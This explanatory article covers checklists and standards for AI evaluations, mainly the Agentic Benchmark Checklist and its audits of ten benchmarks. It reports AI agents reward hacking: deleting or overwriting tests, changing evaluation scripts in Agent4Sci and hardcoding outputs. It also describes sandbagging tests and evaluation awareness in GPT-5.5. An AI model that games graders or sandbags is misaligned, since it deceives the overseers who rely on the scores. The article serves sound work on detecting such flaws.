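# Checklists and reporting standards for AI benchmarks and evaluations

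## How AI evaluations go wrong and what kinds of document try to prevent it

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. The tester gives the system tasks, grades the results and draws a conclusion, for example that a new model writes better code than its predecessor, or that it could help a novice carry out a cyberattack. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which lets people compare systems. An evaluation includes the setup, analysis and report as well as the tasks and scoring.

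AI companies use evaluation results when they decide whether to release a model. In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised in a signed document to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that both the companies and outside evaluators think the science of evaluation is far from sufficient to ensure that AI systems behave as people intend, and that evaluators have no uniform set of rules. Since 2024, researchers, government institutes, companies and independent testers have written checklists, protocols and standards that would provide some rules.

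### From a model to a number

A small coding task shows the steps. A user reports that a web program's password-checking function lets people in when they leave the password blank. The model receives the program's files and the bug report, and must repair the function. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark, consists of tasks like this one, drawn from real bug reports on the code-sharing site GitHub.

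A language model on its own only produces text. To open files, edit them and run programs, it needs a harness (also called a "scaffold"), which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code it uses to work on the task. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI notes that a model may finish a long task with a harness that preserves the state of the work and retries failed actions, but never finish it with a simpler harness. The tester also sets a budget of attempts, time, money or tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. OpenAI cites simulated hacking exercises by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget tested.

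Next, a grader decides whether the model did the task. The grader may be a person, another model or a program. For the password bug, the grader is a few unit tests, which are short programs that call the repaired function and compare its output with the expected output. The function must reject a blank password and accept the correct one.

Models give different answers on different attempts, so testers often run each task several times and combine the results. Suppose a model repairs the password function in 30% of its attempts, so its average score is 30%. If the tester instead counts the task as solved when any one of five independent attempts passes, a measure known as pass@5, the expected score is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If at least three of the five must pass, it is about 16%. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), in which nine countries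 and the European Union take part, therefore tells evaluators in its *Best Practice* (2026) to document the aggregation method along with the metric.

The last step is the claim that someone makes based on the score. OpenAI sorts claims by whether they concern what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold up, or how several models compare under equivalent conditions. The kind of claim affects the choice of harness. A shared harness suits a comparison, but its scores may understate what one of the models could do with tools better fitted to it.

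*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for the middle steps. A system should be able to do the task if and only if it has the ability being tested (task validity), and the grader should report success if and only if the system did the task (outcome validity). Several known failures violate one of these conditions. Others arise from how the tester ran the model, how the model behaved, or what was claimed from the result.

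### Where the number goes wrong

A *broken task* is one that a capable system cannot pass because the instructions are ambiguous, a file is missing, or the pass condition includes something the instructions leave out. Broken tasks lower scores. The password task would be broken if its tests required an error message with a particular name that the bug report never gave. Such faults are common even in benchmarks that people have checked by hand. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) describes an audit of the 27.6% of the benchmark's tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. These tasks made up at least 16% of the whole benchmark, on which the best score at the time was 80.9%. In one example, from the mathematics library SymPy, the task description covers one bug but the tests check the repair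 of three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

A *weak grader*, by contrast, raises scores because it checks too little and passes wrong work. If the unit tests check only that an empty password is rejected, a patch that still accepts a single space counts as a success. According to Zhu and colleagues, missing edge cases in SWE-bench Verified's tests made 24% of the top 50 positions on its leaderboard incorrect.

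*Contamination* also raises scores. It occurs when the system has seen the tasks or their answers in training, or can look them up during the test. For example, the fix for a real password bug is probably in the project's public history, and a model that reproduces it from memory is showing recall rather than the programming ability the tester wanted to measure.

*Reward hacking* means getting credit through a shortcut instead of doing the intended task, which also inflates the score. A model might delete the failing password test, or copy a solution file that someone left in the test environment. Weak grading is a different problem, because an honest but mistaken patch can pass weak tests without any shortcut. Correcting for reward hacking can change a result substantially. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model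 can complete with a given reliability. According to OpenAI, the estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers threw out the successes that came from reward hacking. The boundary between reward hacking and contamination is blurred in practice. OpenAI classifies searching the web for the published fix as contamination, while NAAIMES lists it among the loopholes that models exploit.

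Other failures make a model look weaker than it is. *Refusals* lower a score when the model declines a task it could have done. For example, safeguards against hacking might stop it from working on a password bug. This matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, because a low score caused by safeguards looks reassuring, but someone who bypasses them could still use the full ability.

*Under-elicitation* means failing to draw out an ability that the system has. A tester who gives the model no means of running the program, or cuts it off after a few minutes, will record failures that are weak evidence of its skill. The remedy, called elicitation, is to adjust prompts, tools, harness and budget so that the ability shows. OpenAI wants reports to call a score a lower bound if performance is still improving at the largest budget tried.

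*Degraded model serving* occurs when a tester unknowingly evaluates a worse copy of the model than the one they mean to measure. The provider may have compressed the model to save computing power, or software may be feeding it input in the wrong format. Scores usually fall, and averages may not show why. NAAIMES advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences.

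*Evaluation awareness*, in which a model recognises or appears to recognise that it is being tested, can raise or lower scores. A model may behave better than usual on a test of honesty, or deliberately perform below its ability on a test of capability, which is called *sandbagging*. Apollo Research, a safety lab, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by creating a situation in which high scores might lead developers to remove the ability or block the release. OpenAI reports that the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of the samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's written reasoning that it took the exercise for an alignment test, compared with 0% in the comparison condition. Awareness can evidently occur without sandbagging, but it still weakens the good result, because nobody knows what the model would have done if it hadn't suspected a test.

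A *claim wider than the test* draws a conclusion from a score that the test doesn't support. For example, someone might read a high score on fixing password bugs and similar flaws as proof that the model can secure a company's software. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative outside the specific settings of the test. The Stanford researcher Anka Reuel added that this gets harder as testers move from single models to systems of several agents, because each step adds sources of variation. The error can also understate a model's ability, as when a tester reports a low score from a small budget as proof that the model lacks an ability.

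### Four kinds of document

No single document covers all of this, because different documents govern different parts of the process. A checklist for building a benchmark covers its tasks and graders, ideally before anyone uses them to test a model. One example is the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues published in July 2025. It covers agentic benchmarks, whose tasks require many steps and tools and whose graders judge the outcome. A builder can use such a checklist to find the unstated error name in the password task, but it offers little protection against a tester who later runs a sound benchmark through a poor harness.

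A protocol for running an evaluation sets out the procedure from that point. METR (2024) published an example on 15 March 2024. One aim was a procedure that relies little on the judgment of a few insiders and that an outside evaluator can check.

Reporting standards govern what testers tell readers about an evaluation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., August 2025) proposes one for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It explicitly addresses only the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the evaluation itself. A poor test can therefore meet the standard if its makers describe it fully, but that description gives readers a chance to notice the test's flaws.

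The remaining kind of document sets conditions for the evaluator's access and independence, covering what the evaluator may see, who pays, and who controls publication. The main example is AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) listed it among the standards to which METR staff had contributed. Such conditions address a danger underlying all the technical ones, that an evaluator may have a reason to please the company. Access also limits which failures an evaluator can look for. Apollo, for instance, could not have found the signs of awareness in GPT-5.5 without the model's reasoning records.

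The main documents appeared in this order:

- **March 2024:** METR's example protocol. Guidelines on elicitation from METR (2024) carry the same date.
- **Later in 2024:** BetterBench, by Reuel and colleagues, on the quality of benchmarks.
- **July 2025:** the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.
- **August 2025:** STREAM, and a report on third-party assessments from the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI companies.
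- **By November 2025:** AEF-1.
- **January 2026:** the first public draft of AI 800-2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* the institute invited comments until 31 March.
- **February 2026:** the International Network's points of agreement and disagreement, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.
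- **May 2026:** OpenAI's playbook.
- **July 2026:** the International Network's guide, its first, which the British institute announced in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).
- **September 2026:** an open letter on evaluators who work inside AI companies, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).

### Requirement, instruction and silence

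Two documents that both mention a problem such as contamination can differ greatly in what they require. A useful way to compare them is to ask whether two assessors with the same evidence would reach the same verdict.

UK AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires whoever submits an evaluation to include a log file, in a named folder, showing that a leading model or a human completed at least one sample. A submission without such a file fails. The rule is easy to apply and catches an evaluation that nobody can pass, but it would not catch a benchmark with one working task and forty broken ones.

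An instruction tells the evaluator to check, consider or disclose something but leaves them to judge what is enough. For example, NAAIMES tells evaluators to consider contamination risk when they choose a benchmark. Two conscientious evaluators could both do this and choose different benchmarks.

Disclosure items look like requirements but need more care to classify. STREAM asks whether a report states the number of test items. Any two readers will agree on the answer, but they may disagree about whether forty items are enough to support the conclusion. The question is an exact requirement for reporting the sample size, but only an instruction to disclose when the failure to prevent is too small a sample. Since the same document can contain a requirement on one point and an instruction on another, it has to be classified separately for each failure.

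Advice can include a number and still not be a requirement. NAAIMES suggests setting aside a held-out set for the final measurement, typically 20–30% of the tasks, but describes these percentages in a footnote as a rule of thumb. An assessor would therefore have little basis for failing an evaluation that held out 15%. The accompanying rule that held-out tasks must not overlap with those used for tuning is much firmer, because anyone with both lists can compare them.

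Some documents omit certain failures entirely. OpenAI's playbook discusses hazards including contamination, reward hacking and sandbagging, but not degraded serving, which NAAIMES covers in a paragraph. Some omissions are deliberate, such as those in the NAAIMES guide, whose stated scope excludes tests of safeguards, tests of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results.

Even a requirement that everyone applies the same way may check for the wrong thing. One AEF-1 question is whether any staff on the evaluation also work for the company under test or a direct competitor. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a critique of the standard, Bak-Coleman (2026) points to METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, in which one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR correctly answered "No" to the question. METR itself disclosed the talks, but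 the question could not have revealed them because it covers only current employment.

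## Whether passing a task shows the ability: the Agentic Benchmark Checklist

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist has 43 items for people who build or use agentic benchmarks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues released it in July 2025 and presented a peer-reviewed version, *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) chose to build on it in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* because it was the most comprehensive framework they had found. Zhu, Jin and colleagues also scored ten well-known benchmarks item by item and gave a reason for each score, so readers can see how the wording works in practice.

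### Two equivalences

Task validity ties ability to completion, and outcome validity ties completion to the grade. Where both hold, the grade follows the ability exactly (⟺ stands for "if and only if"):

ability ⟺ task completed ⟺ positive grade

Either equivalence can break in either direction, so there are four ways to get a wrong result:

- An agent may complete a task without the ability. In τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, some customers ask for refunds that the airline's rules forbid. The correct end state is an unchanged booking, and an agent that understands nothing reaches it by doing nothing.
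- An agent may have the ability and still be unable to complete the task. WebArena, which tests agents on copies of websites, includes a copy of Reddit that can become unreachable when an agent exceeds its limit on requests.
- An agent may complete the task and get a failing grade. BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, asks for details of the country with the smallest population. If two countries tie, a query that returns both and a query that returns one are each defensible, but the grader accepts only the result that matches its reference.
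- An agent may fail the task and get a passing grade. One WebArena task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport. The answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, and the language model acting as judge accepted it.

The middle term, "task completed", can be read in two ways. Daniel Kang, in *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, uses the do-nothing agent in τ-bench as the example of failed task validity. That is right if the task is to leave the database in a certain state. But if the task is to look up the ticket, see that it is non-refundable and turn the customer down, the agent never did it, and the fault lies with the grader that passed it. Zhu's slides, which have the same title as the NeurIPS paper, label the empty response a "false success" and, a few slides later, present it as the counter-example to the equivalence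 between ability and task success. A benchmark's builder has to fix the fault under either description, but the choice affects which checklist items the benchmark fails.

Both equivalences are also ideals. "If and only if" assumes that a model either has an ability or lacks it, and a model that repairs a bug in 30% of its attempts fits neither case. A benchmark could also satisfy both equivalences perfectly while its tasks poorly represent the wider ability it is named after, which is a question of construct validity.

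### Where the items came from

Zhu and colleagues collected benchmarks from the release posts and technical reports of eight AI companies from January 2024 to March 2025, and added benchmarks that had won academic awards. They found 78 benchmarks and classified 25 as agentic. They based the checklist on 17 of them.

They drew the items from their own experience of building benchmarks, good practice in existing ones, errors they or others had found, and established advice about particular grading methods. For example, the item on isolating agents from the answers is based on a good practice in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and an error in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. The item on measuring the quality of unit tests comes from a 1997 survey of software testing. Much of the outcome section applies ordinary software-testing advice to graders.

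### The task checks

*Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, the printable form from the Kang Lab at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, numbers the task items 1 to 10; they are T.1 to T.10 in the paper.

The tool items require builders to specify the versions of all tools (T.1), keep outside services accessible throughout the evaluation (T.2), and make the evaluation stop or handle the error if a service fails (T.3). If builders skip these steps, a capable agent can lose marks because it wrote code for the wrong version of Python or because a server was busy.

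The environment items require builders to clear leftover data between runs (T.4), isolate the agent completely from the correct answers (T.5), and use a setup that doesn't change over time, which excludes live websites (T.6). BIRD failed T.4 because it didn't open its databases in read-only mode or restore them between runs, so one agent's mistake could alter the data for the next. KernelBench, which tests agents on writing fast programs for graphics processors, failed T.5. Its grader ran the correct program and then the agent's program in the same process, so the agent's program could in principle read the correct results from memory.

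The remaining items concern the implementation. Someone must have verified that the reference answers are correct (T.7) and that each task is solvable (T.8). The benchmark should include an "oracle solver", a program that solves all the tasks automatically (T.9), and its code should have no vulnerabilities that let an agent pass without solving the task (T.10). An oracle solver is an easy way to find broken tasks, because if a known correct solution fails, either the task or the grader is wrong.

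### The outcome checks

An assessor applies only those of the 20 outcome items that fit the benchmark's grading method. Eight applied to τ-bench, and one applied to MLE-bench, which tests agents on machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle.

A grader that compares the whole text of an answer with a reference tends to be too strict, so it should accept equivalent expressions (O.a.1) and extra words (O.a.2). A grader that only searches the answer for the reference tends to be too lenient. It must handle negation (O.b.1), because "not refundable" contains "refundable", and it must not pass an agent that lists every possible answer (O.b.2). Its reference must also be "sufficiently complex" to prevent guessing (O.b.3). If a language model acts as judge, the builder needs evidence that it is accurate, consistent with itself and in agreement with humans (O.c.1), and a design that resists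 manipulation by the agent (O.c.2).

For code, builders should verify that the tests are correct and of good quality (O.d.1) and measure that quality objectively (O.d.2), for instance by code coverage, the share of the program that the tests run. In one SWE-bench case, the plotting library seaborn mishandled missing values when fitting a curve to pairs of x and y values. An agent's patch removed the missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then differed in length. The unit test deleted x and y values in the same rows, so the columns stayed equal in length and the wrong patch passed.

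Fuzz testing, in which a grader feeds a program many random inputs, has three items: edge cases (O.e.1), all relevant variations, such as data types and memory layouts (O.e.2), and inputs to which the code is sensitive (O.e.3). One KernelBench function, the mean of a softmax, gives the same result whatever numbers it receives. A softmax turns a list of *n* numbers into shares that add up to one, so their mean is always 1/*n*. A program that ignored its input and returned that constant would pass any number of random tests. For end-to-end tests, which simulate a user's whole path through a program, the items require tests to cover all relevant parts (O.f.1) and give results that don't vary by chance (O.f.2). SWE-Lancer lost a mark for fixed time limits, which a slow machine might exceed.

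State matching compares the final state of a database, website or computer with the expected one. The expected states should include every state a successful agent could produce (O.g.1). The grader should check parts of the state that are irrelevant to the task as well as relevant ones (O.g.2), because otherwise an agent can edit the right file and damage another one unnoticed. The expected state should be complex enough that trivial changes don't produce it (O.g.3).

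When a task requires the agent to reason to a single answer, the task description must specify the answer format (O.h.1), and success by guessing must be unlikely (O.h.2). Some tasks, such as training a model to be as accurate as possible, have better and worse results but no correct answer. For these, the checklist has one item, which requires a quality measure that agents cannot exploit (O.i.1).

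### The reporting checks

Thirteen more items cover what builders tell users, since some flaws are impossible or too expensive to remove. They require at least partial release of the benchmark (R.1) and an open harness (R.2). Builders should guard against contamination, for example with a private test set (R.3), and plan regular updates (R.4). They should also explain how the tasks relate to the ability the benchmark is meant to measure (R.5) and state whether the benchmark tests models or whole agent systems (R.6).

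Three items cover known flaws: what the builders did about them (R.7), a discussion of their effect (R.8), and a numerical estimate of that effect (R.9). The rest cover statistical significance (R.10), guidance on interpreting flawed results (R.11), human or other non-AI baselines (R.12), and the results of trivial agents, such as one that does nothing (R.13).

Zhu and colleagues rewrote BIRD's reporting as an example of the reporting they wanted. For R.9, they start from a check of 500 tasks in which 11.65% of the reference queries were wrong. They estimate the true success rate as *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*₀, where *e* is the share of wrong queries and *p*₀ is the measured success rate. The leading system's measured rate of 74.9% becomes 0.1165 + 0.767 × 0.749, or about 69%. Once they add sampling error, the system could rank anywhere from 1st to 13th.

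The formula assumes that a wrong reference always reverses the grade, so any answer that disagrees with a wrong reference must be correct. This seems doubtful for weak systems, whose answers can differ from a wrong reference and still be wrong. The formula raises the lowest score on the list from 6.3% to about 16%. So R.9 has a clear pass condition, the presence of a quantitative analysis, but it doesn't test whether the analysis is good.

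R.13 may be the most useful item on the list relative to the effort involved, since running an agent that does nothing is almost no work. Of the ten benchmarks Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, passed it, because its paper reported results for a plain search engine.

### Ten benchmarks assessed

The authors chose ten open-source benchmarks that together covered all the abilities and grading methods in their collection. For each applicable item they gave a score of 1 or 0, and then averaged the scores within each part. The project's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, lists the results as percentages:

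| Benchmark | What the agent does | Task validity | Outcome validity | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solves hacking challenges | 100 | 100 | 69 |
| MLE-bench | Enters machine-learning competitions | 90 | 100 | 92 |
| GAIA | Answers questions as a general assistant | 60 | 100 | 54 |
| τ-bench | Serves airline and shop customers | 100 | 50 | 46 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs software bugs | 100 | 50 | 31 |
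| OSWorld | Operates a desktop computer | 80 | 67 | 46 |
| SWE-Lancer | Does freelance programming jobs | 80 | 50 | 54 |
| BIRD | Writes database queries | 60 | 50 | 46 |
| WebArena | Uses websites | 40 | 50 | 46 |
| KernelBench | Writes programs for graphics processors | 80 | 0 | 54 |

Seven of the ten benchmarks failed on task validity, seven failed on outcome validity, and all ten had limitations in reporting. Cybench was the only one with no failures on either kind of validity, and only MLE-bench reported statistical significance.

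"Failed" here means that the benchmark missed at least one item. The seven benchmarks that failed task validity include MLE-bench, whose prompt didn't give the versions of Python and the machine-learning library PyTorch, and WebArena, which missed six of ten items, including the one on verified reference answers. The averages separate these cases better than the count does, but some are based on very few items. MLE-bench's 100% for outcome validity is based on one item, and KernelBench's 0% on three.

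For five benchmarks, the authors also put numbers on flaws they had found:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Reported error | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing passes the tasks that call for a refusal | 38% | Overestimate |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Printing the whole database passes the same tasks and a few more | 40% | Overestimate |
| SWE-Lancer | The agent can overwrite the tests | Up to 100% | Overestimate |
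| KernelBench | Random tests vary the values but not the shape or memory layout of the data | 31% | Overestimate |
| WebArena | Lenient text matching and an unreliable model judge | 1.4–5.2% | Overestimate |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | The grader relies on details of web pages that have since changed | 28% | Underestimate |

These numbers measure different things. The SWE-Lancer figure is the score of an agent built to cheat. The benchmark kept its tests in a password-protected ZIP archive, but anyone can list and replace files in such an archive without the password, so an agent could swap each test for one that always passes. The figure shows how much an agent could gain by cheating, not that any published score was too high. The τ-bench figures likewise come from agents designed to be useless.

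The KernelBench figure comes from real programs that an earlier project had published. The authors had o3-mini write additional tests for a sample of them, checked those tests by hand, and ran them on the whole collection. They found that the share of correct programs was 31% too high. For OSWorld, they found that changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks, and reported that the best open-source agent of the time scored 28 percentage points too low as a result. Since 13 out of 46 is 28%, this is the largest error that the broken tasks could cause.

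Weak tests in SWE-bench Verified raise scores by only about two points on average, but they still cause leaderboard errors because many systems have similar scores.

The assessments are weak evidence that the checklist finds unknown flaws, because some of its items came from the same benchmarks it was used to assess. The authors list τ-bench as the source of the lesson behind the items on guessable answers and trivial states, KernelBench as the source for two of the fuzz-testing items, and SWE-Lancer as a source for the item on isolation. Each benchmark then fails the items it inspired. A fair test would apply the checklist to benchmarks that played no part in its design and compare the findings with those of a thorough independent audit.

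### The airline tasks in τ-bench

An agent that stops immediately passes 38% of the tasks in the airline part of τ-bench. In these tasks, the customer wants something the agent should refuse. The grader checks whether the database is in the expected state and, for some tasks, whether the reply contains a required text. When the agent should refuse, the expected state is the original one and no text is required, so an agent that does nothing passes on every attempt, and repeating the test doesn't expose the flaw. According to Zhu, this agent's 38% is higher than the 35% scored by o3-mini-high, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

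Suppose that another agent scores 50%. Out of every 100 tasks, 38 call for a refusal and 62 are solvable. If the agent passed all 38 refusal tasks, it solved only 12 of the 62 solvable ones, or 19%. But if it failed all the refusal tasks by granting every request, it solved 50 of the 62, or 81%. The same score could therefore come from an agent that can do very little or from a competent one that grants requests it should refuse. In general, an agent that scores *s* percent, where *s* is above 38, has solved at least (*s* − 38)/62 of the solvable tasks.

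Results from real agents show that they don't pass the refusal tasks automatically. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a public comparison of AI agents, reports results for 14 models on 50 airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, but at least seven models scored below 38%, including GPT-5 at medium effort with 30% and DeepSeek R1 with 10%. If 19 of the 50 tasks call for a refusal, DeepSeek R1, which passed only five tasks in all, must have failed at least 14 of those 19. Presumably it changed bookings it should have left alone. Leaving such bookings alone is part of a customer-service agent's job, and these tasks do test for it.

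It would therefore be a mistake to subtract 38 points from every agent's score or to drop the refusal tasks. Reporting the two groups of tasks separately would remove most of the ambiguity. A stricter grader could also check that the agent looked up the ticket and told the customer why it refused.

The retail part of τ-bench has the same flaw, but doing nothing passes only 6% of its tasks. A few other tasks in each part use text from the database as the expected answer, so an agent that only prints the whole database passes those too. In total, that agent passes 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. The 40% includes the 38%, so the two errors in the table above don't add up to 78%.

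### Repairing CVE-Bench

The authors' main evidence that the checklist helps builders is their revision of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications. Its grader checks whether the agent successfully carried out one of several specified attacks, such as making a service unavailable.

One flaw concerned time-based SQL injection, a way to read a database that doesn't display its contents. The attacker sends a query that uses the SLEEP command to make the database pause if a guess about the hidden data is right. A slow response confirms the guess. CVE-Bench's grader looked for SLEEP in the database's log. But a query can contain the word without the database executing the command, so an agent could pass by putting SLEEP anywhere in its query. The authors traced this flaw to checklist item O.g.1, on including the right end states, and found that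 it had inflated performance by 32.5 points.

The other flaw concerned an attack in which the agent tricks the web application into contacting a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether something had contacted the server. The agent was on the same internal network, so it could contact the server directly without attacking the application. After the authors blocked these direct requests, success rates fell by 10 points.

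Zhu and colleagues summarize the reduction in overestimation as 33%, which matches the SLEEP repair alone. Both bugs were real and the corrections were large, so the case shows that working through the checklist can uncover serious errors in a benchmark that competent people had already published.

The CVE-Bench case is weak evidence of how well the checklist would work for others. Zhu is the lead author of both CVE-Bench and the checklist, and knew the benchmark's code better than most outside users would. No other team spent the same time reviewing CVE-Bench without a checklist, and no one independently counted the remaining flaws. Zhu's team found the server problem by running trial attacks and noticing that agents always passed, which made them suspect a bug. Reading the grader's code with a list of questions might not have revealed it. The paper attributes this discovery to T.9, although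 in its own assessments T.9 is the item on the oracle solver.

### How much judgment the scoring took

Some items require little judgment, such as whether a benchmark's harness is public (R.2) or whether its paper gives the results of a trivial agent (R.13). Others depend on terms such as "sufficiently complex" or "comprehensive", with no threshold attached. A reference answer of "4" is clearly too easy to guess, but the checklist doesn't specify how many possible answers would be enough. The reason given for passing Cybench and GAIA on the guessing item is that the correct answer is complex enough to prevent trivial guessing, which only repeats the item. The result for T.10, the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities, depends on how hard someone has looked, yet finding none after an hour gets the same score as finding none after a month of attacks.

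The authors seem to have interpreted the same item differently in several of the published scores. WebArena failed T.10 because an agent that does nothing can pass some of its tasks. τ-bench passed T.10, with a comment that the authors had found no vulnerabilities, although such an agent passes 38% of its airline tasks. The authors counted that flaw under two outcome items instead, so τ-bench scored 100% for task validity. On T.1, Cybench passed because agents can check the tool versions themselves, while MLE-bench failed because its prompt doesn't state them, even though its agents also run code and could presumably check.

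τ-bench would have failed on task validity under the standard applied to WebArena, and MLE-bench would have passed under the standard applied to Cybench. With both changes, the total would still be seven, but the set of benchmarks would be different.

Scoring each item 1 or 0 also leaves no room for partial credit. KernelBench received full marks for describing, discussing and quantifying its flaws, even though the assessor noted each time that what it had done was not sufficient. Another assessor could easily have given three zeros for the same work, which would have lowered its reporting score from 54% to 31%.

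Many scores rest on what a benchmark's own paper claims. Cybench passed the items on verified answers and solvable tasks because its paper describes the verification, and OSWorld passed them on similar grounds. This is reasonable as a first step, but it measures whether the builders reported a check more than whether the check worked. The WebArena score sheet in Zhu and colleagues' paper gives a pass for evidence of the model judge's accuracy, citing an appendix to the WebArena paper. But the main text lists the same item as one that WebArena violates, and gives an example in which the judge accepted an answer of 53 minutes when the correct answer was 63.

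SWE-bench Verified raises a similar problem. It passed the item on verified tests, but the stated reason, that the tests came from GitHub and the paper mentioned no verification process, sounds like grounds for failing it. The pass is still defensible because OpenAI had software developers vet the benchmark. The benchmark also received 100% for task validity, on the reasoning that each task is a real bug with a known repair. But a known repair doesn't guarantee that the tests will accept other correct repairs. OpenAI's later audit found tests that reject correct solutions in at least 16% of the benchmark.

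The project's team did all ten assessments, and the published score sheets give one score and one short reason per item, so readers can't calculate from them how often two assessors would agree. Measuring this agreement would be useful and would need only a small experiment, since ten benchmarks give at most a few hundred scores to compare.

### Use by others

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only 17 benchmarks from a period of about 15 months, and that their checklist is not exhaustive. They also note that new abilities may bring problems it doesn't address, and that their ten assessments describe the versions that existed at the time, since builders can revise their benchmarks.

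Benchmark builders have since used the checklist to assess their own work. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment-banking tasks, reports in an appendix that it satisfies all relevant criteria. Some of the supporting evidence is good. An agent that does nothing scores zero because it produces no files to grade, and the automated grader agreed with human grades more consistently than a second human did. But the builders themselves decided which criteria were relevant and what counted as satisfying them.

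A more informative case is Agent4Sci, from *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026). It gives coding agents the paper, code and data from a published scientific benchmark and 12 hours to beat the best published result. The researchers first tried this with the original code on 12 tasks, and the agents severely gamed the evaluation in five. For example, they reported results for a favourable part of the test data, changed the evaluation script, or wrote the final outputs directly into the program.

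The researchers then rebuilt the setup so that the working agent no longer sees the held-out test data. A separate agent runs the submitted model on that data, and a third agent, the auditor, reads the transcript for signs of cheating. They tested this auditor and auditors from two other model families on the five transcripts with known gaming, and all three caught every case. The auditor flagged no runs in the main experiments.

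Their self-assessment against the checklist is two paragraphs of prose, without item numbers or scores. It covers isolation from the test data, independent scoring, the release of code and data, and variation between runs. The main gap they name is that they didn't include a comparison with human researchers (R.12), because they couldn't get the right experts for long enough.

Another appendix of the same paper describes a gap that the self-assessment leaves out. In one Agent4Sci task, PFDelta, the agent must build a model that predicts the flow of power through an electrical grid. On the small grids used, a classical method called Newton-Raphson finds the exact solution, and the evaluation script doesn't measure how long it takes. Zhong and colleagues explain that an agent can therefore get a near-perfect score just by calling the classical solver. They corrected the metric for a separate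 three-day experiment but kept the original in their main results, where PFDelta shows the largest improvement, 64.4%.

That result appears to be genuine, since the agent achieved it by changing how the model was trained. Still, O.i.1 is meant to rule out quality measures that agents can exploit. The researchers knew about this problem and described it openly elsewhere, but their prose summary did not address O.i.1. An item-by-item assessment would have required them to answer it in writing.

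Mohl and colleagues, some of them from the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to turn the items into criteria that different people or programs could apply to transcripts of actual runs. They set aside the 13 reporting items and excluded eight others because transcripts are poor evidence for them or there are easier ways to check them. For instance, the tool versions in T.1 can be checked without a transcript. They judged eleven of the remaining items particularly suitable, then merged and reworded a selection into four flaws: access to the answers, failing tools, unclear answer formats and vulnerability to guessing.

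They also replaced the yes-or-no score with four levels: no evidence of a flaw, possible evidence, a clear flaw that doesn't seem to affect validity, and a clear flaw that changes whether the agent passes. Even with written rubrics, the human reviewers had to settle ambiguous cases by discussion.

Their approach makes "no flaw found" more precise. Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's transcripts contain a certain flaw and a human reviewer notices it 80% of the time. The chance of finding nothing in one randomly chosen transcript is 1 − 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.96, and the chance for 75 transcripts is 0.96⁷⁵, a little under 5%. If the reviewer finds no flaw in 75 transcripts, that is reasonable evidence that the flaw affects fewer than 5% of runs. An automated scanner that catches only half the cases would have to check about 120 transcripts to provide the same evidence. The result holds only for the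 model that produced the transcripts, because a more capable model may use a shortcut that an earlier model did not.

Other researchers have automated the auditing of benchmark tasks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to cross-check the instructions, solutions and graders of scientific benchmarks, at a cost of less than $15 for 50 tasks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) audited 168 benchmarks and found serious problems in more than a quarter of the tasks.

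## Whether a score supports the claim made from it

Suppose a model solves 60 of the 100 challenges in a hacking benchmark, and its developer announces that it has strong "cyber capability", more than a rival that solved 55. The announcement could be wrong even if every task is solvable and every grade is correct. The developer is inferring general cyber capability from hacking challenges, which is justified only if the benchmark has construct validity. The developer is also making a statistical inference from the 60 observed successes to the rate the model would achieve over many runs and many similar challenges.

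### What 445 benchmarks claimed to measure

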